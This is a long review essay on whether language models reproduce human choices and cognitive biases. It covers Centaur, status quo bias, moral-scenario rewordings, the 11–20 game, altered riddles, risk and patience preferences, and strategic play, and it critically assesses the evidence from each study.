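In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice with the participant's earlier choices as input. A harder test is to let it play alone, with its own earlier choices as input. In one such test, it repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain rewards. It earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did.

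Centaur also performed well when Binz and colleagues took a learning task about spaceships from its training data and retold it with magic carpets. It scored 0.51, where lower is better, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model. It also beat Llama on a task with an added third option and on logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning data. These results are better evidence of general learning than success on familiar tasks, but they do not show what Centaur does when a small edit reverses the meaning of the instructions.

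A model can predict people's choices without making them the way people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that replicates behaviour also shares people's cognitive mechanisms, and argues that anyone who evaluates a fine-tuned model has to examine its training data closely. Binz and colleagues checked for memorisation and found no evidence that Llama had memorised the experiments before fine-tuning. In *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the same study, Binz, Akata and colleagues say that a unified theory of cognition is still the next step. Their data came largely from experiments on learning and decision-making, with a strong bias towards Western participants, and they still planned to add social psychology and economic games. Centaur did predict people's choices in one set of economic games outside its training data, but its main results provide little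 evidence about trust.

### Status quo bias in conversation

Agents usually face a decision in the middle of a longer exchange. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) studied status quo bias in such exchanges. This bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. They had 1,100 people chat with a bot and then make a decision. In one scenario, an academic chooses between two colleges and may already work at one of them. Some participants first answered simple questions about their preferences, while others had to compare and remember figures.

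People showed the bias in all three scenarios. After the simple chat, 74% chose a moderate-risk investment when they already held it, compared with 22% when they held the high-risk one, a bias effect of 52 percentage points. The effect was 37 points for a road-safety budget and 17 points for the colleges.

Pilli and Nallur then gave agents the participants' demographic details and chat transcripts and asked the agents to make the same decisions. They report that GPT-4.1 showed a bias in exactly the scenarios where people did, as long as the prompt only asked it to act as a participant. When they told it to be highly susceptible to biases, it exaggerated them. The newer GPT-5 matched people less well.

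The human benchmark behind this result is faulty. Pilli and Nallur report that people showed no bias in the investment scenario, but their effect sizes match a comparison between the share of people who kept the moderate-risk investment when they held it (74%) and the share who kept the high-risk one when they held that (78%). That difference would be zero even if everyone always kept what they had. They therefore counted a 52-point bias as no bias, and credited GPT-4.1 with matching people when it scored close to zero.

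The same problem affects the college scenario, where people scored 0.46 and GPT-4.1 scored 2.78 out of a maximum of 3.14. If Pilli and Nallur calculated both scores in the same way, GPT-4.1 chose the same college almost every time, regardless of where the academic already worked. That would show a strong preference for one college and no status quo bias.

Their results on individuals do not depend on this measure. GPT-4.1 predicted individual decisions with a precision of 68.5% at best, and replacing the participants' replies with random text lowered it only slightly. The agents were therefore relying mostly on the scenario and the bot's questions, and very little on what each person had said. The scenarios come from a 1988 paper on status quo bias, and Pilli and Nallur caution that the models may be matching patterns from similar decision problems in their training data.

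## The view that models imitate familiar wording

A second view centers on Pilli and Nallur's caution that models may be matching patterns from their training data. On this view, agents look human in well-known experiments because their training data describes those experiments or very similar ones. The resemblance should then disappear when the wording no longer has its usual meaning.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model, like any machine learning system, should do well on new inputs that resemble its training data, but that this resemblance is between strings of tokens, not between meanings or tasks. This is because a model receives every text as a string of tokens and learns to predict how such strings continue. Post-training does not remove the problem, because it also works through text. They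 therefore expect a model to give almost the same answer to two sentences that differ by one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. This would be a serious flaw in a simulated participant, since researchers run studies to learn how people respond to something new.

The argument's step from tokens to meanings is open to dispute. A model receives tokens, but it converts them into internal representations, and training can shape these to reflect meaning wherever that improves prediction. "Wrongfully convicted" and "rightfully convicted" look alike, but very different sentences tend to follow them, so distinguishing them helps a model predict text. The argument's conclusion is therefore a prediction that experiments have to test.

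*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a 2026 study of mathematics problems, describes a test for whether a model relies on memory. Such a model should keep its answer after a small edit that changes the problem's meaning, and may no longer give that answer after a paraphrase that preserves the meaning. A model that works from the meaning should change its answer after the edit and keep it after the paraphrase.

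### Early cases

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic written problems from cognitive psychology. They noted that its training data probably included the same or similar problems, and that small changes to the wording could make it answer incorrectly. They therefore added new tasks generated by a program, which GPT-3 could not have memorised word for word.

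A similar dispute arose over theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Kosinski had reported that models solved standard tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman's reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who reads the label without looking inside should expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that the character would expect chocolate.

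*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) points out that adults, like models, sometimes fail altered versions of the task. A model may also fail because it has only read about transparent plastic and knows too little about it, which would be a different weakness from not understanding beliefs.

### Thirty moral scenarios

Schröder and colleagues tested their argument on people and models. They started from a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) They wrote a second version of 30 of these scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. In one case they changed a single letter, so that someone who cut off a local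 elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

A total of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on human choices. Their prompts included a few example scenarios with ratings.

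People's mean rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.9 to −3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, people's rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, and GPT-4o-mini's from 3.86 to 3.81. Across the 30 scenarios, people's average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale eight times, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

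| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios are easy to reach, because people's average ratings were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also reach a correlation of 0.99 with those averages. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the same problem in a separate study of 60 situations. Two OpenAI models' ratings correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly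 from them in 52 of the situations.

The correlations on the reworded scenarios also need a benchmark, because people's average ratings there lie closer to the middle and are harder to match. Going by the table, someone who ignored the new wording and reused people's ratings of the originals would score 0.54. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better, and Llama and Centaur did only slightly better. This is strong evidence that the two OpenAI models were largely rating the familiar version.

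One reply is that some of the new scenarios are so bizarre that a sensible reader might suspect a mistake and answer the question the writer probably meant. In one, a man blocks his wife "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens", and in another, someone closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. But the instructions warned both people and models that strange words were not errors, and GPT-4o-mini also failed on an ordinary sentence. When the scenario changed from a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon to one running the course to win, the model's rating went from −3.8 to −3.9. People gave the honest runner only 1.22 on average and disagreed widely, so some of them may have misread the sentence too.

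The differences between the models are harder to explain with this argument. All four learned from text, yet Llama's ratings moved almost three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's. Models therefore seem to differ in how sensitive they are to meaning. Schröder and colleagues also tested only half of the prediction, because they did not write paraphrases that kept the meaning but replaced most of the words. However, when they changed the format of the original scenarios, for example from "You see a man lashing his pony" to "Person X lashed his pony", the models still agreed closely with people.

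### Centaur without its instructions

If Centaur relies on familiar patterns, it should predict people's choices even when the prompt no longer explains the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat specialised cognitive models on all four when the prompt contained only the record of choices and outcomes, and also when the prompt included a false instruction to always answer "J". When the prompt contained only the earlier choices, Centaur beat them on two tasks.

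Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Its success without instructions is some evidence for this, but a person's earlier choices are also legitimate evidence about the next one, since people tend to repeat or alternate. The false instruction to always press J is a weaker test. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the record showed participants who did not always press J, so a good predictor would infer that they were not following the instruction.

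Centaur also predicted people's behaviour significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the three altered conditions, so its predictions depended partly on the instructions. A commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought four tasks were too few to refute the Centaur programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

### The 11–20 game

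Anthis and colleagues took their example of models that vary too little from the 11–20 money request game. Each player requests 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if they request exactly one less than the other player. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose this game in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* partly because it is less famous than other economic games, so models are less likely to have memorized it.

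The game measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. Someone who does not think about the other player requests 20, the largest safe amount. Someone who expects the other to request 20 does better with 19, which pays 19 + 20 = 39. Someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a player at any higher level k expects an opponent at level k − 1 and makes the best response (BR):

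a(k) = BR(a(k − 1))

Here a(k) is the amount a level-k player requests, so a(0) = 20, a(1) = 19, a(2) = 18 and a(3) = 17. In the original experiment with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, or level 3.

Gao and colleagues had eight models from early 2024 play the game 1,000 times each. No model matched the distribution of people's choices, and GPT-4 and the Claude 3 models mostly chose 19 or 20. The models' explanations suggest that shallow reasoning was not the only cause. Both Claude models sometimes wrongly described the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes justified a high number as fair to the opponent.

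The answers also depended on the language of the prompt. GPT-3.5 chose middling depths of reasoning more often in Chinese than in English, while GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a "rational" or a "human" player concentrated its answers on depths that people rarely show. Giving the models the demographic details of 143 real participants did not make their choices more varied or more human-like. Gao and colleagues did not have people play in the four languages or under the two role descriptions, so these results show that the models are unstable, but not how much people's answers would have changed.

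Two variants of the rules provide a better test, because people had played both. In the first, a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other requests 11. This draws attention to 20, and people chose 19 more often. In the second, any request from 11 to 19 pays 17 shekels plus any bonus, so going below 19 no longer costs anything. People's choices barely changed. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers in all three versions, which matches how people responded to the second variant but not the first. GPT-4 had explained its choice of 19 as an aversion to losses, but it still did not go lower in the second variant, where it would have lost nothing by doing so.

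Gao and colleagues tested for memorisation by asking each model 100 times to recite the instructions of two games: the 11–20 game and the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The models recited the beauty contest instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time and the 11–20 instructions almost never. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. The contrast between the games fits the view that human-like play comes from familiar text, but the games also differ in their rules, and two games are too few to isolate the effect of fame.

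Examples of human answers made the models' choices more like people's, mostly because the models copied the examples. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models' choices clustered around those numbers. After fine-tuning on the 108 original choices, GPT-4o produced a distribution that Gao and colleagues could not distinguish from people's. This shows that GPT-4o learned those choices, but it doesn't show that the model would behave like people in another game.

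### Do newer models track the meaning?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are small or old by current standards. None of the models in these two studies was a reasoning model, so they reasoned before answering only when prompted to. Larger models, or models that reason before answering by default, might detect what has changed.

Being large and recent does not guarantee that a model will notice when a familiar riddle has changed. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including several released in 2026, solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A group of 100 people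 solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But a model could recite many of the riddles and still solve most of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet Claude solved 35% of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86%.

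The comparison with people is not quite fair because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who knows the horse joke by heart might also blurt out its usual answer. They also tested all the models with thinking modes off, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning helps.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B fell back on the standard solution when researchers subtly altered famous puzzles and mathematics problems. One prompt stated explicitly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo, so a model can evidently process a changed condition and still override it.

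Results on altered theory-of-mind stories are more favourable. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's changes, because newer models might have seen the published ones. They compared reasoning models with other models, and ran Claude with thinking on and off. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to altered stories and prompts. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the correct answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

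Studies of what happens inside models also count against pure imitation. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models fail on most problems after researchers disguise all the meaningful words, but they still solve 20% to 30% and refine their internal representations of the problem as they work. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* concludes that models assemble their answers to false-belief stories from reusable parts, including a general mechanism for detecting divergence. A model that had merely stored the stories would not need such parts.

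*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to Gao and colleagues. Zhang and Sarkar tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on games changed so that the published solutions no longer worked. In their version of the 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for asking exactly two less than the opponent, but only 8 for asking one less. Against a request of 70, undercutting by two earns 68 + 24 = 92, while the well-known strategy of undercutting by one earns 69 + 8 = 77.

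In another of their games, five players sit in a ring. Each earns a bonus for requesting three less than the left neighbour and a smaller one for requesting seven more than the right neighbour. The best requests at successive levels of reasoning are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot find them by subtracting the same number each time. When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the models generally chose the right request, even at ten levels. Their mistakes came from miscounting the steps rather than miscalculating the best response. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the opponent's depth of reasoning from 30 past moves.

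These models were clearly responding to the rules they were given, but that does not make them more like people, who reach a reasoning depth of about four at most in such experiments. Zhang and Sarkar told the models what depth to respond to, so the models' accuracy shows what they can calculate, not how deeply they reason when they choose the depth themselves. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests that models may still make this choice from memory, picking a depth that suits the type of game instead of working it out from the particular game.

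## The view that models have stable tendencies of their own

A third view holds that training gives each model tendencies of its own, which persist when the prompt changes and may or may not match people's. On this view, it is normal for a model to follow unfamiliar rules closely yet not play like people, as the models that Zhang and Sarkar tested did. For example, an agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value would choose a 25% chance of $1,000 over a sure $240 however the choice was worded, whereas most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents took the sure $240.

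Researchers therefore need to test stability and human-likeness separately, comparing an agent's answers across prompts for stability and with people's answers for human-likeness.

### Patience and risk

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) studies language models as economic decision-makers, not as stand-ins for people. In its patience test, a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The later sum varies in small steps, and the model answers each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year should wait a year only if the later sum is above about $105. A model's patience score is the interest rate that best fits all its choices, and a second score measures how closely the choices follow that rate.

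Across 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025, the rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but one model scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for consistency. Fish and colleagues then gave six of the models 36 variants of the prompt at a single delay. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the patience score, while the choice of prompt explained 0.31%, which was not significant (p = 0.73).

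However, the 36 variants differed only in the user's name. Fish and colleagues used names stereotypically associated with white or African-American men or women, which is a reasonable test for demographic bias. (They found bias only in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and only by gender.) The variants are a weak test of wording, because the description of the choice never changed. The 97.9% also depends on how much the models' rates differ. In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 11.3%, while the other five models' rates ranged from 3.8% to 6.8%. Including one unusual model makes the prompt look less important. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether any of these rates is human-like.

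Another test in *EconEvals* shows how an average can hide instability. Agents assigned workers to tasks over 30 periods, with the conflicting goals of raising revenue and equalising pay. A score of 0 means full priority for equality and 1 means full priority for revenue. Every run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so it seems to have had two ways of doing the task and to have varied between them from run to run. Its average of 0.19 looks like a mild preference for equality and does not show this variation.

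In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) varied the wording much more. The models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. A model that is indifferent between the two when the sure amount is 10 is risk-neutral, and one that is indifferent at a lower amount is risk-averse. The researchers reworded the prompt in 37 ways without changing its information, for instance by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". In 31 other versions, they added a sentence that should not matter, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer.

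The rewordings and the added sentences each moved the indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 by at most 0.004 tokens, compared with about 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. These figures exclude the 20% of versions with the most deviant results, so they understate the largest effects of wording. Even so, they are much stronger evidence of stability than the results of the test with names.

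Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability to newer models being more likely to calculate expected values and pick the higher one. A model that does this gives the same answer when a gamble is reworded but its numbers stay the same. This makes newer models unlike people, whose choices depend heavily on how a gamble is described. Models also appear to weigh losses differently from people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) measures this with λ, the weight given to a loss relative to an equal gain. Someone with a λ of 2 needs a possible win of about $20 to accept an even chance of losing $10. Estimates for people are around 2, but those for nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

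A tendency can be stable within one model and still change in its successor. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the indifference point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a value the researchers count as neutral. Claude Opus 5 did not follow this trend. It was more averse to risk and more sensitive to the subject of the choice, so more capable models from different developers do not all arrive at the same attitude.

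Models also differ on tasks other than gambles. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences for flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's favourites stabilised quickly under repeated sampling, but they differed widely between models. The choice of model affected the preferences more than the wording of the prompt did.

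Other results suggest that this stability is limited. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated risk attitudes from the internal scores that twelve models gave to investment options. All twelve were averse to risk, but their estimated preferences changed across prompts. Internal scores can reveal shifts too small to change a model's answer, which may partly explain why this method finds less stability. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences are highly sensitive to context. Their preferences among 15 countries formed clusters, but the clusters varied, so a bias towards Global North countries was not a dependable feature of the models. An agent whose choices stay the same when a gamble is reworded may still change its preferences when its situation changes.

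### Preferences and beliefs in more advanced models

Models' own tendencies, if they have them, may be more human-like in some kinds of task than in others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. They tested a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of four developers. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to losses, unknown odds and waiting. The other ten tested beliefs for errors such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy.

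One preference question has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classed that pattern as human-like, a sure choice in both parts as rational, and any other pattern as neither.

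The table gives the change in the share of answers, in percentage points, after allowing for differences between developers.

| Comparison | Preferences: human-like | Preferences: rational | Beliefs: human-like | Beliefs: rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models against older models | +27 | −23 | −33 | +41 |
| Large models against smaller ones | +22 (not significant) | −33 | −16 | +24 |

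More advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro shows this pattern most clearly. On five of the six preference questions, most of its answers were human-like, and on all ten belief questions, most were rational.

The figures for preferences are based on only six questions. Repeating the questions added little, because a large model gave the same kind of answer to most of them in all 100 runs. The comparison by size is also doubtful. It treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and GPT-4o is newer and scored slightly higher on a general test of knowledge.

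Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings made the models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. In survey experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues, however, training on human ratings made models less like human respondents, which counts against the first suggestion. The imitation view could explain both the human-like preferences and the accurate beliefs. Texts about a famous probability puzzle usually give the correct answer, whereas texts about a famous choice between gambles report what most people chose. A model that had learned both kinds of text well would look rational on beliefs and human-like on preferences. The questions closely follow published experiments, so the results cannot rule this out.

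Extra instructions give mixed evidence for this view. Telling the models to think as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points on preferences and three on beliefs, as one would expect if their tendencies were stable. But when the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described, the share of rational answers to three of the preference questions fell by 29 points, apparently because describing the biases prompted the models to show them.

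In one forecasting task, the accuracy of large models depended on the prompt in a way that people's did not. The task was to predict the next numbers in a series. People tend to overestimate how long an unusually high or low value will last. The models' short-term forecasts were nearly free of this error until the researchers told them the type of formula behind the series. The same information had made no difference to people.

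All 12 models date from 2022 to 2024. Mikaelson and colleagues found that later models moved towards risk neutrality and away from typical human choices. They used gambles that differ from the questions in the earlier study, but their result means that preferences may not keep becoming more human-like as models advance.

### Differences in strategic play

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that people and models play games differently for a lasting reason, and that the differences survive changes of model generation and prompt. The paper reviews 15 comparisons and proposes a theory to explain them:

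human choice = strategic choice + δ

model's choice = strategic choice

The strategic choice is the solution that standard game theory gives. δ is how far people miss it because they cannot do the full calculation. Teo argues that in well-known games a model can retrieve the solution from its training data and skip the calculation, so its δ should be close to zero. In unfamiliar games it should make errors, but of a different kind from people's.

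The review contains evidence against the theory that models simply play the textbook solution. The standard solution to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but in one study GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Models also shared more than people did in dictator games, where the selfish solution is to give nothing. The studies still support a difference between people and models.

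Teo proposes a useful test in which researchers give people and models at least five paraphrases of the same game. People's deviations from the strategic choice should vary little across the paraphrases, with a standard deviation below 20% of their average. A human-like deviation that a model has retrieved from text should vary more. Teo agrees with the imitation view on this point, despite predicting a lasting difference between models and people.

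A second paper by Teo, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that agents play at a fixed depth of reasoning, which depends on the size of the model and the type of game. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under 360 combinations of settings. In one game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

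People usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less and less. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions from models of every size rose slightly, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the largest model kept contributing at all but one of the temperature settings. It contributed more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game but not to which round it was in.

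Flat contributions are weak evidence that agents do not update their beliefs. In a separate test, Teo told the largest model how much the others had contributed on average. Its own contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally. Four copies of this player could update after every round and still settle at a steady level, because none of them would start to free-ride. Human groups usually include some free-riders. Researchers could test whether flat contributions come from a fixed depth of reasoning or from a lack of variety among players by putting the model in a group with players whose contributions decline.

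The finding also may not extend to larger models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, so it clearly responded to the end of the game.

Affonso's results also show that a new generation of models can go from cooperating less than people to cooperating more, or the reverse. In the prisoner's dilemma, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round games, but this is only a rough benchmark because the models played repeated games. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. That comparison exaggerates the change between generations, because Nano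 is the smallest model of its generation and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Overall, cooperation was better predicted by a model's developer than by its size, generation or reasoning ability. This fits the idea that tendencies come from how a company trains its models, and it means a company can change them without intending to.

### Four kinds of deviation

If models only copied human biases, their errors should at least point in the same direction as people's. Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues (2025), in *How human is the machine?*, tested this in ten experiments on well-documented biases, with 66,000 conversations. They found four kinds of deviation from human behaviour:

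- a bias that is weaker than in people, or absent
- a bias that is stronger than in people
- a bias in the opposite direction
- inconsistent answers to the same or similar prompts, whether from one model at different times, from different models or in different studies.

*A Warning for AI Biases at Work* (2024), an earlier set of six experiments, gives examples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 showed the reverse of human anchoring, and GPT-3.5 showed the reverse of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. In a framing experiment, GPT-3.5 chose the risky option 85% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%. Both models learned from human text, so a difference this big must come mostly from how OpenAI built and trained them.

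Biases that run opposite to human ones are hard to explain as copies of human behaviour, so they support the view that models have tendencies of their own. Inconsistent answers count against that view, at least where the same model changed its answers over time. However, companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a shift after a delay may reflect a new version. An update would not explain why answers differ between similar prompts on the same day.

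### Where the three views differ

Control perturbations, such as a new layout, cannot show on their own whether a model has a human-like bias or a tendency peculiar to that model, because both should persist. Rewordings that change the meaning are the best test of imitation. Context changes and new model generations help to distinguish a real resemblance to humans from a tendency of the model's own.

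The view that models have stable tendencies of their own is the hardest of the three to refute, because it does not specify in advance what those tendencies are. It still implies that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should affect a model's answers less than switching to another model. Researchers can also make the view more precise by measuring a tendency on one set of prompts and using it to predict the model's choices on another.

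| View | Control perturbation | Meaning-changing rewording | Context change | New model generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resemblance is real | The bias effect stays close to people's | The bias effect changes as people's does | The bias effect changes as people's does | The bias effect stays close to people's or moves closer |
| Models imitate familiar wording | The bias effect survives small edits but may vanish in a full paraphrase | The old answer persists although the meaning has changed | The bias effect appears where the context resembles known texts | Human-like results improve more on published tests than on new ones |
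| Models have their own tendencies | The bias effect is stable, but its size or direction may differ from people's | The answer follows the new meaning by the model's own rule, such as expected value | The bias effect stays the same or changes in ways particular to the model | The bias effect may change sharply, in a direction that depends on the developer |

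## Whether cognitive biases persist when wording, content or history changes

Researchers found strong bias-like effects in early language models, but others soon reported that newer models no longer showed them. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used ideas from psychology to look for errors in two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. In a test inspired by the framing effect, they put an unrelated function before each programming problem, containing a single useless line such as one that prints "Hello world!". Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without the extra function and 2.4% to 10.6% with it, depending on the line. It copied the useless line into its answer 81% of the time.

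An anchoring test added to Codex's prompt a function that began like the correct solution and then went wrong. When the prompt also included at least one line of the correct solution, 32% to 61% of Codex's answers contained the loop from the faulty function.

These tests only loosely resemble the human experiments. Both versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes, whereas an extra function changes what kind of file the model seems to be completing. Codex had learned to continue code, and a useless function in a file may well be followed by another. No programmers took the test for comparison. The results show that the preceding text strongly influenced the models, but not that the influence was human-like.

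The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a 2023 study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, which found that GPT-3 made intuitive errors like people's, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. The study used problems such as those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

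A newer model may simply have learned the published solutions to such problems or become better at arithmetic. Neither change would remove a bias in a choice with no correct answer, such as the choice between the two programmes in the disease problem. To find out whether biases in general had disappeared, researchers had to test many of them in unfamiliar situations.

### Thirty biases in 200 scenarios

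Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models on 30 biases. For each bias they wrote a pair of templates that differed only in the feature meant to cause it. They filled the templates with details from 200 management scenarios, such as a manager at a drug company deciding whether to begin the next phase of a trial. With five versions per scenario, this produced 1,000 pairs for each bias. They reversed the answer options in half of the tests. For most biases, the score for a pair was

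score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a bias in the expected direction. Ratings of 6 and 3 on a seven-point scale give a score of 0.5. So do ratings of 2 and 1, while 7 and 6 give only 0.14, so a shift of one point counts for much more at the low end of the scale.

Most biases were positive on average. The framing effect averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Anchoring averaged 0.39 and was positive in all but one model. Other biases varied much more between models. In-group bias, for instance, was 0.00 in GPT-4o and 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B. Status quo bias was strongly reversed on average, meaning that the models tended to prefer change.

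The positive results are evidence against the simplest version of the imitation view, in which a model shows a bias only when it recognises a published experiment. Few texts describe anchoring in a telecommunications company's promotion budget. But the averages do not show how much each bias varied between the 200 scenarios.

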